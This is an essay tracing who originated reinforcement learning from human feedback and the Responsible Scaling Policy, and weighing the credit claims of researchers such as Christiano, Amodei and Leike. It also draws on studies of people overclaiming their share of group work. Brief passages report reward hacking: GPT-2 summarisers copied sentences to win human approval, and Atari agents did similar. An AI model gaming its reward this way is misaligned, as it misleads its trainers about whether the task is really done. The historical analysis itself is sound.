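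The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 339 visitors to a Chicago museum, randomly assigning them to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a built-in counter for one minute, then estimated their percentage of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. In teams of six whose members rated only themselves, the total was 123%. The average overestimate per person was still small, since members claimed about 20% on average when the true average had to be just under 17%.

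In another experiment, 1,962 people recalled real groups they had belonged to. Those who remembered a large group and rated only themselves claimed shares of the work that would total 236% if every member had claimed as much. We can't check these answers against the groups' actual work, but recalling a real group is more like being interviewed than a handgrip contest is.

Cosmos' *Work in a big team?* points out that the business students had no reward for inflating their share. Schroeder told PsyPost that people were surprised by the extent of the overclaiming and "think their reporting is accurate". Students overclaimed less when they listed the other members' names before rating themselves, even though they didn't rate anyone else. An interviewer could similarly ask what each co-author did before asking about the speaker's own part, which usually reduces overclaiming but doesn't eliminate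 it.

### Managers and applicants

Schroeder also describes experiments in which teams searched for words in puzzles. Some teams had a manager who encouraged the others or coordinated the work, and some had a passive observer. Managers believed their teams would have done significantly worse without them, although both kinds of team found roughly the same number of words. When the experimenters secretly told managers to harm their teams, the managers overestimated the harm too.

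Workers and managers in a game disagreed about how much the managers had done. Workers gave the managers more credit after watching a video of them planning strategy before the game. So when a manager says "I shaped that project" and the person who wrote the code says "my manager mostly left us alone", both may be sincere, because each saw a different part of the work.

Incentives add deliberate exaggeration to sincere error. Kinnl, Moeller and Walter (2023) paid some participants to state their contribution truthfully and gave others a reason to exaggerate it. Men and women overestimated their contributions equally when they had reason to be truthful, but men exaggerated more than women when they stood to gain from it, even at a teammate's expense. The experiment shows that sincere overestimation and deliberate exaggeration are distinct, though in an ordinary interview we can't tell how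 much of a claim comes from each.

Scientists' claims in funding applications probably contain both. In *Almost Always Unequal*, Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025) analysed 46,910 claims by applicants to two Canadian programmes, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers. Applicants had to state what percentage of the work they had done on each publication. On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%. On three-author papers, first authors still claimed 77%, while second and third authors claimed 41% and 37%, which brings the total to 155%.

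These averages come from different people describing different papers. A student who is second author may do more of the work than second authors usually do, so part of the excess may be real. The applicants also expected that no co-author would see their claims. A podcast guest has more reason to be careful, because co-authors can listen.

### "Co-inventor" and "principal architect"

In interviews about alignment research, people claim or receive credit through words like "founder", "pioneer" and "inventor" rather than percentages. The sociologist Robert Merton's *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) explains why scientists care so much about such words. Merton argued that disputes over who was first are too common to blame on a few vain people. Scientists give their results away, and recognition for being first is their main reward, so even a modest scientist has reason to defend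 a claim. Scientists are also expected to be modest, which makes them ashamed of wanting credit. When Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, Darwin told a friend that he had thought he wouldn't care about being first, but found that he did.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton described how credit goes to people who are already well known. If a famous scientist and an obscure one write a paper together, readers tend to credit the famous one. Merton relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been listed as a coauthor.

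This may have happened with RLHF. Amodei's public biography describes him as "the co-inventor" of the method, while TIME calls Christiano one of its principal architects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which reported their first project at OpenAI, has six authors: Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Amodei. Leike, Martic and Legg worked at another company, DeepMind, which a reader could not tell from the two descriptions. Amodei and Christiano may be better known for RLHF because they did more, because they became prominent for other reasons, or both.

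The labels also have different authors. TIME introduced Christiano as an architect, but he didn't describe himself that way in his published answers, so a historian would be wrong to quote the label as his claim. When TIME asked him how RLHF developed, he began with work that came before OpenAI and then said what "we" did.

Credit is hard to assign in large part because "inventor" can mean someone who had the idea, made it work, managed the people who did, or persuaded others to adopt it. Christiano's history of the project in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows how many people could claim to have done one of these things.

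| Kind of contribution | Who could point to it |
|---|---|
| Proposing the approach | Christiano, who wrote about it in 2015, and researchers with earlier human-feedback methods |
| Deciding what the first project should be | Christiano, and Amodei, who persuaded him to use real human feedback |
| Carrying out the first project | The six authors, in proportions that the list of names does not reveal |
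| Extending it to language models | Alec Radford, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and their colleagues |
| Getting it into products | Ryan Lowe, who led that effort, and his team |
| Persuading others to work on it | Christiano, who says he wanted to motivate work on its deeper faults |

Both labels are defensible on this evidence. Amodei was Christiano's manager and an author of the paper, and he changed an important part of the plan. We know about that change from Christiano, who had no obvious reason to invent it. He also credited his manager, whereas workers in the word-search experiments tended to overlook what their managers had done. But persuading a colleague to use human feedback is different from thinking of the method, and a reader can't tell from "co-inventor" which of these Amodei did.

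American patent law defines "inventor" more strictly. An inventor must have contributed to the conception of the invention, so managing the work or following instructions is not enough. Many readers probably assume that biographies use something like this standard, though nobody expects biographies to meet it.

People who dispute a label often agree on the facts. Two people can agree about everything that happened in 2017 and still disagree about who invented RLHF. It would help to ask what each person did, using verbs such as "proposed", "coded", "approved" and "paid for", because documents can confirm or refute those answers but can rarely settle who the "inventor" was.

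### When credit turns into blame

People in alignment research don't always want a larger share of the responsibility. If RLHF helped to start a dangerous race between companies, the researchers who developed it look better if they played a small part. *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* offers some evidence that people assign responsibility differently for good and bad outcomes. Participants rated group members as more responsible for a decision that earned a reward than for one that earned nothing. The gap was larger when the person they were rating stood to receive the reward, and larger still when they were rating themselves.

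Missing a small reward is much less serious than contributing to a catastrophe. The couples and the managers overestimated their part in bad outcomes too. So a researcher may remember their own role too vividly but also want to make it sound smaller, and we can't predict which tendency will be stronger.

Christiano's estimate of his own impact shows how hard such statements are to interpret. In the footnote he later added to his essay, next to the estimate of a few days, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, but not the top 10.

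The ranking describes the same work as the few days, but sounds less modest. The few days also fit his figure of a few tenths of a percent, since 0.3% of four years is between four and five days. Admirers could quote the ranking as an honour and critics could quote it as a confession, while someone defending him could quote the few days and leave out the ranking.

We can't tell from the estimate whether Christiano was being modest, immodest or accurate, because nobody has measured how much credit he deserves. Nor can we tell how much RLHF mattered, because the estimate combines RLHF with the training of language models.

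His motives don't settle the matter either. A small estimate helped his case against his critics, but in the same footnote he conceded that his contribution was "in some sense" a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. He then argued that bringing forward a shock like ChatGPT by a week did no major harm and might even have been good. So he defended himself partly by arguing that the effect was small and partly by arguing that it wasn't very harmful.

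Even a deliberate attempt to seem modest would be hard to recognise. Stein (2020) had 58 people write stories in pairs, alternating sentences so that each wrote half. Other people read the stories and learned that a writer had claimed too much or too little credit. They judged writers who overclaimed as less warm and no more competent. Yet Schroeder reports that groups also dislike people who claim too little, and often suspect them of dishonesty. A researcher who wants a good reputation may do best with a claim that sounds fair, and an honest researcher would try to make the same kind.

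A better way to test for self-interest is to check whether someone applies the same standard to benefits and harms. In his essay, Christiano credits early work on RLHF with significant value for alignment and assigns it little responsibility for faster AI, the combination most favorable to him. But if RLHF was inevitable, the early work should get less credit for the benefits as well as less blame for the harms.

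His argument for treating them differently is that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, so he expects them to account for little of its overall progress. The same work could matter much more to alignment, which had few researchers at the time. The argument may be right, but it depends on judging what other people would have done and when, and self-interest could easily bias that judgment.

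Christiano's critics also have reputations to protect. The larger RLHF's commercial effect was, the better Habryka's earlier warnings look. If we discount Christiano's low estimate of that effect because it suits him, we have to discount Habryka's high one for the same reason.

### Silence and claimed descendants

Interests can also affect which influences people mention at all. A researcher who got an idea from a blog, a science-fiction novel or an anonymous forum post might cite a respectable paper instead. One of Anthropic's founders recalls, in a conversation that Anthropic filmed, that in 2014 there were "just some things you couldn't say" in AI research. Another says that AI researchers seemed to regard ambitious ideas as forbidden, and that this made it hard to talk about safety. (The strategic aims of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by several researchers in this circle,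 are a related matter.)

If the founders remember correctly, researchers had a reason to keep quiet about classical AI-risk ideas. That doesn't show that any particular researcher did so, since a missing citation could simply mean that the researcher had never read Bostrom. To test this, we could compare a conference paper with its drafts and with what the same person wrote at the time for a friendlier audience. If their forum post credits Yudkowsky and the paper they wrote that month doesn't, they may have left him out because he was a low-status source, or because a reviewer demanded cuts.

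The incentive may since have reversed. Having worried about advanced AI in 2014 can now make someone look far-sighted, so researchers may too readily remember reading *Superintelligence* early on. We should be more suspicious if they began mentioning the book only after such worries became respectable.

Older writers, meanwhile, gain credit when later work is traced to theirs. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that celebrated methods in deep learning repeat ideas his group published around 1990. He gives dates and papers, so anyone can check whether his work came first and how similar it was. But coming first doesn't show that his work influenced the later methods. The same would be true if people who developed the classical ideas about AI risk claimed that RLHF came from them.

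Writers could also have reason to deny their influence. Someone who believes that today's AI companies are endangering everyone may be uncomfortable hearing that their books inspired those companies. That discomfort could lead them to deny the influence or to exaggerate their guilt. These are hypotheses about motives, and a motive to distort the truth is not evidence that anyone did so.

### Whose idea was the Responsible Scaling Policy?

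In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to test its models for dangerous abilities and strengthen its safeguards as those abilities grew. In the filmed conversation, someone asks the co-founders whose idea it was, then suggests an answer, "Was you and Paul?" One of the co-founders agrees and says he and Paul Christiano first talked about it in late 2022.

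He says they first considered stopping at a particular scale until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single stopping point seemed strange, so they moved to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stronger precautions. They thought it would be better for a third party to develop the policy, because other companies would be less likely to adopt it if it came from one company. Christiano "went off and designed it", many features changed, and people at Anthropic worked on their own version. The co-founder remembers writing at least one of several drafts.

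The question was leading, so his first "yeah" deserves little weight. The details that follow are more useful because they separate the original conversation from the design and the drafting. He also credits Christiano with the design, though he could easily have left that vague in a company video.

The documents from 2023 support part of this account. In its announcement on 19 September, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, with originating the broader framework that inspired its policy. ARC Evals published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September. In an October post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that he had recently been refining and advocating for the idea. He could have written that whether or not the idea began in a conversation with someone at Anthropic.

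The co-founder seems to have misremembered the order of events. He says Anthropic announced its policy within a month or two of Christiano announcing the concept, but Anthropic's post came out a week before ARC Evals' post. He may have been thinking of an earlier announcement to a smaller audience.

It is harder to say who had the idea first. Anthropic's acknowledgement appears to credit ARC Evals, which would leave the co-founder with less credit than he claims. But if he is right that they wanted the policy to come from a third party, we would expect the public documents to emphasise that third party, whether Christiano had the idea alone or worked it out with the co-founder. Messages or drafts from late 2022 might show which happened. Without them, we have good evidence that Christiano's side designed the framework, but only the co-founder's recollection that he helped to think of it.

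## Who originated safety-motivated learning from human feedback?

The dispute over the Responsible Scaling Policy comes down to a few conversations in late 2022. RLHF has a much longer history, and many of the people in it were not trying to make AI safe. "Who originated it?" can mean at least five things:

- Who first trained machines on people's evaluations of their behaviour?
- Who first had a machine learn a reward from comparisons?
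- Who proposed this as a way to align advanced AI?
- Who made it work with deep learning?
- Who carried it over to language models?

Christiano has a claim to part of the last three. He and his co-authors openly credited earlier researchers with the basic technique.

### Christiano's account

Christiano lists the steps in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*:

- 2015: He published his first post on the subject. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI systems, to judge a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then to train the model towards actions that scored well. He contrasted this with trying to define human values formally.
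- 2017: He joined OpenAI full time. Amodei talked him out of starting with synthetic feedback, and the first project was "surprisingly successful".
- Mid-2017: Geoffrey Irving joined. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to study it.
- 2018 to 2019: Irving's larger team finished its first language-model project, after building a lot of infrastructure while colleagues were developing GPT-2.
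- Between then and 2021: Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. A follow-up paper improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team began applying it, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Others studied tasks in which people need AI help with the parts.
- Start of 2021: Christiano left to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over the team.

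Other people's statements support several of these dates. Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei about three weeks after the first paper came out, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. He didn't name the third person, but he also mentioned the theorem-proving work of "my friend, Geoffrey Irving" as though Irving still worked somewhere else. That fits Christiano's memory of when Irving arrived.

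Leike's move to OpenAI is also well supported. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) said in his introduction that Leike had joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind. In another interview, Wiblin introduced him as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021. Both hosts probably got this from Leike, so they count as one source, though a different one from Christiano.

Christiano's essay is a history of his own involvement, though readers could easily mistake it for a history of the method. His remarks about Leike and DeepMind are accurate, but he mentions Leike only as his successor and DeepMind only as the place Irving went next. He leaves out that Leike, then at DeepMind, was the second author of the 2017 paper. Anyone who relied on the essay alone would conclude that Leike arrived in 2021 to run a programme that other people had built.

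### What did the others say at the time?

DeepMind and OpenAI announced the work a day apart in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. In DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg called it the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety and warned that getting a goal slightly wrong could cause "undesirable or even dangerous behaviour". In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray also opened with safety and warned of "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". The wording is so similar that one team probably borrowed it from the other, or they drafted it together, so we shouldn't treat the posts as independent evidence. They do show that both companies gave safety as a reason for the work at the time, although OpenAI had something to gain from this, since its post ended by inviting readers to join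 its safety team.

Amodei also told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. He wanted to show that they could, with the new paper and the earlier "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Some people were convinced. Others told him that this was machine-learning work and that they did not see how it connected to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Amodei accepted that they might turn out to be right. *What just happened?* said years later that nobody can recognise the safety motive by looking at the method, and people were already saying this in 2017.

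Amodei was also open about wanting the work to be useful beyond safety. He told Wiblin that the method could both help with safety and solve tasks whose rewards were too hard to write down. The blogger jefftk spoke to him in the same period and recorded his view that the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for today's problems (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). A later account that gave only one of these motives would be incomplete.

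Leike had come to the subject separately. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he became interested in AGI safety around 2012, while reading online during his master's degree. He then wrote a doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter about AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a general agent that nobody could run. He moved from theory to experiments after deep learning produced agents that played Atari games and Go well.

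A 2016 workshop paper supports part of this. Leike was an author of the paper, which is about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, and the 2017 paper cites it when discussing which comparisons to ask people for. He had therefore been working on scarce feedback before the collaboration published anything, but this doesn't show whether he proposed any part of the joint project.

In March 2018, Leike described the work as a small step towards deciding what objective to give an AGI (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). People could, for example, teach a household robot without being experts in reinforcement learning. He has since said that when he began the project, he thought the team would more likely than not fail to make it work so well in the time available. That agrees with Christiano's description, "surprisingly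 successful", but both men gave these accounts after the method had become famous.

The role of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is harder to determine. He was an author of the paper and of DeepMind's post, which its three authors wrote in a single voice. Legg had also done his doctorate under Hutter, so he and Leike shared an interest in general agents that hadn't come from OpenAI. The author lists show that he took part, but not whether he proposed the collaboration, supervised it or helped design the experiments.

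John Schulman's contribution is clearest in the technical details. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and the 2017 team trained its simulated robots with an algorithm that he and his colleagues had published in 2015. That algorithm was a general tool for reinforcement learning, so the team's use of it doesn't make him an originator of RLHF. "AI safety via debate", a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, confirms that Irving was working on debate soon after he joined OpenAI.

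### Which differences are real contradictions?

These people mostly emphasise different things. Amodei first told Wiblin about "this recent paper that Paul and I wrote", which leaves out four authors, but he named all six later in the interview. In an interview about Anthropic, he told the Future of Life Institute that the company's founders had worked on "the original RL from Human Preferences". He was probably just identifying a paper that he and another founder, Tom Brown, had helped to write, but someone who read the phrase on its own could take it as a claim to have invented the method.

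They also explain the project's purpose differently. Christiano connects it to the views he held in 2015. Amodei presented it as progress on two of the "Concrete Problems", reward hacking (an agent exploiting flaws in its reward function) and supervising a system when people can't check everything it does. Leike talked about the objective of a future AGI. All three accounts could be accurate, because six people can join a project for different reasons.

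Leike's description of the work's novelty is harder to reconcile with the record. He told Wiblin that the project was a step in a direction that "wasn't explored very much before". A few months earlier, he and his co-authors had described "a long line of work" on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings and cited ten papers. DeepMind's post mentions no earlier work on human feedback, while OpenAI's acknowledges that others had explored it and links to four examples.

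Leike may have meant that few people had explored learning from human feedback as a way to make AI safe, since Wiblin had just asked about making machine learning safe. If so, he was right. But a listener would probably conclude, wrongly, that hardly anyone had trained agents on human feedback before 2017.

One factual disagreement is between two documents' accounts of the results. DeepMind reported in its post that the method "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, including Breakout. In the conference paper, the team reported that the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout but improved substantially, reaching a score of 20. The paper's account was of runs with synthetic feedback, and DeepMind may have been describing runs with human feedback in the post. Both texts have the same three DeepMind authors, so the difference can't be explained by the companies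 remembering the work differently.

The label "RLHF" can also mislead. In 2019 Leike called his work at DeepMind "reward modeling". Four years later Filan fairly described his work from those years as reinforcement learning from human feedback. A historian who searched Leike's older interviews for the newer name could miss the most relevant passages.

### Training by approval

People thought about teaching machines with praise and blame long before AI safety researchers did. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that would learn from "pleasure" and "pain" signals. In 2001 Charles Isbell and colleagues reported on Cobot, a program that operated in a text-based online world and adjusted its behaviour when users rewarded or punished it. There may be no good answer to who first trained a machine on human evaluations, because it depends on what counts as a machine and as an evaluation.

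TAMER is a more direct predecessor of RLHF. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, introduced it in 2008, and the name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. (Stone had also worked on Cobot.) It works like this:

1. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing one of two keys.
2. Because people take a moment to react, the program divides each signal among the agent's most recent actions.
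3. It uses these examples to learn a model that predicts how the trainer would respond to any action in a given situation.
4. The agent takes the action with the best predicted response.

The agent doesn't plan ahead in the original version because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads.

In a 2009 paper, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone gave practical reasons for building TAMER. Trial and error is expensive for a machine that drives a car or invests money, and someone who understands a task should be able to teach it to a machine without knowing how to program. They had people train agents to play Tetris and to drive a simulated car out of a valley. Their reasons had nothing to do with AI getting out of control, but TAMER had a model of human judgement, in effect a reward model, nine years before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper.

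TAMER is enough to refute the claim that the reward model came out of alignment research. The weaker claim that alignment research is why companies now use reward models could still be true.

### Learning from comparisons

TAMER's trainers gave feedback on individual actions. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a method based on comparisons in 2011. Their robot demonstrated a behaviour, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. The program learned from the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour was, used the estimates to generate a better one, and repeated the process.

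In a 2012 follow-up they explained the motive with the example of robot swarms. An expert can hardly write a reward function for a swarm, or demonstrate what every robot in it should do, but can still say which of two performances looks better. Leike made much the same argument seven years later, when he told the Future of Life Institute that he could recognise a backflip although he couldn't do one. Anyone who works on the problem is likely to think of this argument, so the similarity is poor evidence of influence.

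Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues presented another preference-based method at the same 2011 conference. One of their examples was cancer treatment, where it is hard to put a number on a patient's death but easy to say that survival is better. Their program learned which action to prefer in each situation, not a reward. It is therefore preference-based reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help establish who first learned a reward from comparisons.

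If we count game-playing programs, Gerald Tesauro is an older candidate. In the late 1980s he trained a neural network to score backgammon positions by comparing pairs of them, using the moves that human experts had preferred. Akrour and colleagues have a good claim to being the first to use comparisons of whole behaviours, but who came first again depends on how broadly we define the method.

In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli made an important addition by having their program ask about short stretches of behaviour instead of complete performances. They assumed that the trainer had some ideal way of behaving in mind and preferred whatever came closest to it, and the program worked out the most probable ideal from the answers. The answers came from a simulated trainer.

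### What did the 2017 paper add?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, states that its algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues and that its way of asking for feedback "closely follows" Wilson and colleagues. It distinguishes its method from TAMER on the grounds that TAMER learns from ratings, has the person watch the agent as it acts, and had only handled tasks that an agent can learn far more quickly. The paper claims to have scaled human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complicated behaviour.

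In the new system, a person saw two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model scored a clip by adding up the rewards it predicted for each moment. If clip A scored *a* and clip B scored *b*, the model predicted that the person would choose A with this probability:

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The program adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the person's choices as well as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

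The simulated robots learned nearly as well from 700 human comparisons as from the true reward. The results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The best-known demonstration was a backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI said its staff had spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

These numbers help us assess Christiano's memory that other researchers had thought the approach impractical. The team devoted much of the paper to the expense of human feedback. They argued that using it directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive, and claimed to cut the amount needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. We would expect this emphasis if the team had met the objection Christiano remembers, but it doesn't show how many researchers had raised it.

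The comparison with Wilson and colleagues also makes Amodei's advice look more important. Christiano's team criticised their method because nobody had tested it with real people. If Christiano had used only synthetic feedback, as he had considered doing, critics could have said the same about his paper. The team still ran many experiments with synthetic feedback, including tests of which parts of the system mattered. Christiano may therefore be describing a change in what the project set out to prove more than a change in the experiments.

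In September 2017, three months after the June paper, Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich, Vernon Lawhern and Peter Stone released Deep TAMER, which combined TAMER with deep learning and used 15 minutes of human feedback to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. They could have read the June paper, but they probably started their work before it appeared. Their project grew out of Stone's earlier research on human trainers. This is some of the best evidence for Christiano's view that somebody would have developed deep learning from human feedback, at least for games, even if nobody had been worried about advanced AI.

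### Two versions of the related work

The paper has a conference version and a longer preprint, which contain different histories of the field. A researcher who read only one could draw the wrong conclusions about who influenced whom.

| Earlier work | Conference paper | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Same basic approach; simpler tasks; people judged whole performances | Adds that they used hand-coded features and robots with only four degrees of freedom |
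| Wilson and colleagues | Closely followed in how the system asks for feedback; never tested with real people | Explains their method and doubts that it would extend to complex tasks |
| TAMER | Cited through work from 2012 and 2013 | Also cites Knox and Stone's 2009 paper |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | No discussion | Describes the new method as a possible special case |

TAMER dates from 2008, three years before Akrour's first paper. Someone who relied on the conference paper's citations would date it to 2012, a year after Akrour's paper, and would get a quite different picture of who learned from what.

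The last row could mislead people in another way. In the preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their work "could also be seen" as a specific instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework that Chan's paper built on. They were classifying their method, and could have noticed the connection after designing it. A historian who found only this sentence might still conclude that RLHF came from assistance games. The shorter conference version leaves the sentence out, possibly because of page limits.

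The same caution applies to Wilson and Akrour. A citation proves only that the authors knew of a paper by the time they published their own. "Closely follows" naturally suggests that the team took the technique from Wilson and colleagues, but Christiano may have worked out the approach first and learned of the earlier papers from a colleague.

We know of at least one way that could have happened. The team thanked Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot for reading drafts, and cited as earlier work a 2016 paper the two had co-written on learning rewards from people's scores. They may have told the team about the older research before the project began, or pointed out missing references at the end. Dated drafts would help distinguish these possibilities, as would any mention of Akrour or Wilson in Christiano's writing from 2015 and 2016.

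### Who proposed it as a way to align AI?

Knox, Stone and Akrour gave other reasons for their work, so the safety motive must have come from elsewhere. Christiano and his colleagues stated their motives in the introduction to their 2017 paper. They first gave an ordinary reason, that many useful tasks have goals nobody can write down precisely. They then connected this difficulty to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match our values, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other works. They wrote this for a mainstream machine-learning conference, before RLHF had any commercial success.

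Amodei supported Christiano's claim to have been an early advocate. In 2017 he told Wiblin that Christiano had written a lot about AI on his blog and was probably one of the people who had done the most to encourage clear thinking about the problem and connect it to current AI. Amodei had less reason then to give anyone too much or too little credit for originating RLHF, because few people outside the field had heard of it.

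But Christiano wasn't the first to suggest training machines on human reactions to keep them safe. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that a machine should learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what it had learned as the reward for much more intelligent machines. Hibbard had no working system, but his plan has the same two parts as RLHF, a model of human reactions and a machine trained to score well on that model. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such a reward might fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

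Christiano may have read about this exchange on LessWrong, but that would show only that he knew of it. His proposal also differed in an important way from Hibbard's, which called for machines to respond to how people feel. Christiano wanted people to evaluate what a system does and what they expect to follow from it. He also expected simple versions to have problems.

We can credit Christiano with proposing a particular version of the idea, arguing for it persistently and helping to get it built. That he was the first to think of it is a much stronger claim, and Hibbard's proposal is a good reason to doubt it.

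### From games to language models

Christiano credits Irving with most of the initiative for this step. Christiano had planned a language-model version himself, so he could easily have claimed more credit.

The team published its first result, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in September 2019, which agrees with Christiano's date. Daniel Ziegler is the first of its eight authors and Irving the last, a position machine-learning papers often give to a senior researcher. Christiano, Amodei, Brown and Radford are also authors, so the team overlapped considerably with the people who had worked on games and robots.

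They trained versions of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved continuing text in a particular style, such as a cheerful one, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough to get good results. The other two involved summarising. With 60,000 comparisons, the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the original. People rated these summaries highly, but the researchers suspected that this was because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. This was a form of reward hacking, which the earlier team had also seen in Atari games.

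Later papers support the rest of Christiano's sequence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Lowe, Christiano and others, fits Christiano's description of a more polished follow-up. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's models for following users' instructions, lists Lowe as a team lead, which is consistent with Christiano's essay crediting him with leading the production work. The paper also lists Leike as a team lead.

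In 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler trained a text-producing neural network with a reward learned from people, before OpenAI's team did. They collected human judgements of 800 machine translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used that model as the reward for a translation system, which improved as a result. They found ratings on a five-point scale easier to learn from than comparisons, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues had found with robots.

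Kreutzer and her colleagues built their system only to translate, while OpenAI adapted GPT-2, a general language model, to several tasks. Whether that difference matters depends on the claim. ChatGPT clearly descends mainly from the OpenAI work, which involved many of the same people and methods from 2017 to 2022. But the translation work is a serious counterexample to the claim that nobody outside the alignment community would have applied learned human rewards to text. It's an imperfect one, because it appeared a year after the 2017 paper, and Kreutzer's team may have learned from that paper.

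### How surveys draw the ancestry

Later writers choose different starting points, partly because they are tracing different things. Kaufmann and colleagues begin in 2011 with preference-based reinforcement learning, which makes sense for a survey organised around the technical problem of learning behaviour from comparisons. This starting point gives TAMER a smaller role, since its trainers made no comparisons.

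Lambert's history goes much further back and includes economics. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, for example, a shopper's purchases are evidence of the shopper's preferences. Similarly, in RLHF, a person's choice between two clips is evidence of a hidden reward.

The 2017 paper takes its formula for predicting people's choices from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, and connects it to work by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. The preprint also compares it to the Elo system for rating chess players. It cites all of these, so statistics and psychology are documented sources of the mathematics. The preprint doesn't cite Samuelson. Revealed preference is a reasonable intellectual ancestor, but there is no evidence here that it influenced the design.

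A survey of methods would also leave out what distinguished the alignment researchers. They took up an existing technique because they thought it might help control much more powerful systems, and they kept working on it for years when it had little commercial value.

| Question | What participants say | What documents show | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first trained machines on human evaluations? | OpenAI's 2017 post acknowledges earlier work | Cobot in 2001 and TAMER in 2008, with Turing's proposal in 1948 | High that it predates alignment research; low for any single "first" |
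| Who first learned a reward from comparisons? | The 2017 team credits Akrour for the basic approach and Wilson for how it asks for feedback | Akrour and colleagues in 2011; Tesauro's backgammon network in the 1980s if game positions count | High that it predates the 2017 paper; moderate that Akrour's group was first for whole behaviours |
| Who proposed it as a way to align AI? | Christiano dates his first post to 2015; Amodei praised his writing in 2017 | A safety motive in the 2017 paper; a related proposal by Hibbard in 2001 | High that Christiano was an early and important advocate; low that he was the first to have the idea |
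| Who made it work with deep learning? | All describe a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind | Six authors from both companies; Deep TAMER three months later | High for the team; low for how to divide the credit within it |
| Who carried it over to language models? | Christiano credits Irving with starting the larger team | OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2; a related translation system in 2018 | High for the line that led to ChatGPT; moderate for Irving's personal role; low for a claim to be first with any kind of text |

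## Were language models scaled up so that human feedback would work?

In 2019, OpenAI's safety team trained versions of GPT-2 with human feedback. Some people now believe that OpenAI made its models large because safety researchers wanted models capable enough to learn from such feedback. If they are right, alignment researchers share responsibility for the GPT series itself as well as for a way of training it.

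The best evidence that language models were scaled up for human feedback is a remark by Dario Amodei. In a filmed conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, released by the company in December 2024, he said that RLHF on top of language models "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Since he said "whole", any other reason would make the remark literally false, but it is harder to say how much of it is true.

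### Four explanations in a minute

The remark sounds less sweeping in context. Jack Clark, a co-founder, had just said that making models bigger kept working on one project after another. Another co-founder, apparently Jared Kaplan, added a safety reason. He said that people worried at the time that AI would become powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with us, and that a language model would have to absorb a lot of what people know but never spell out. Amodei cut in to bring up human feedback. Someone else then said that the scaling work was also part of the safety team's effort to forecast AI trends, which the team hoped would get people to take both the team and safety seriously.

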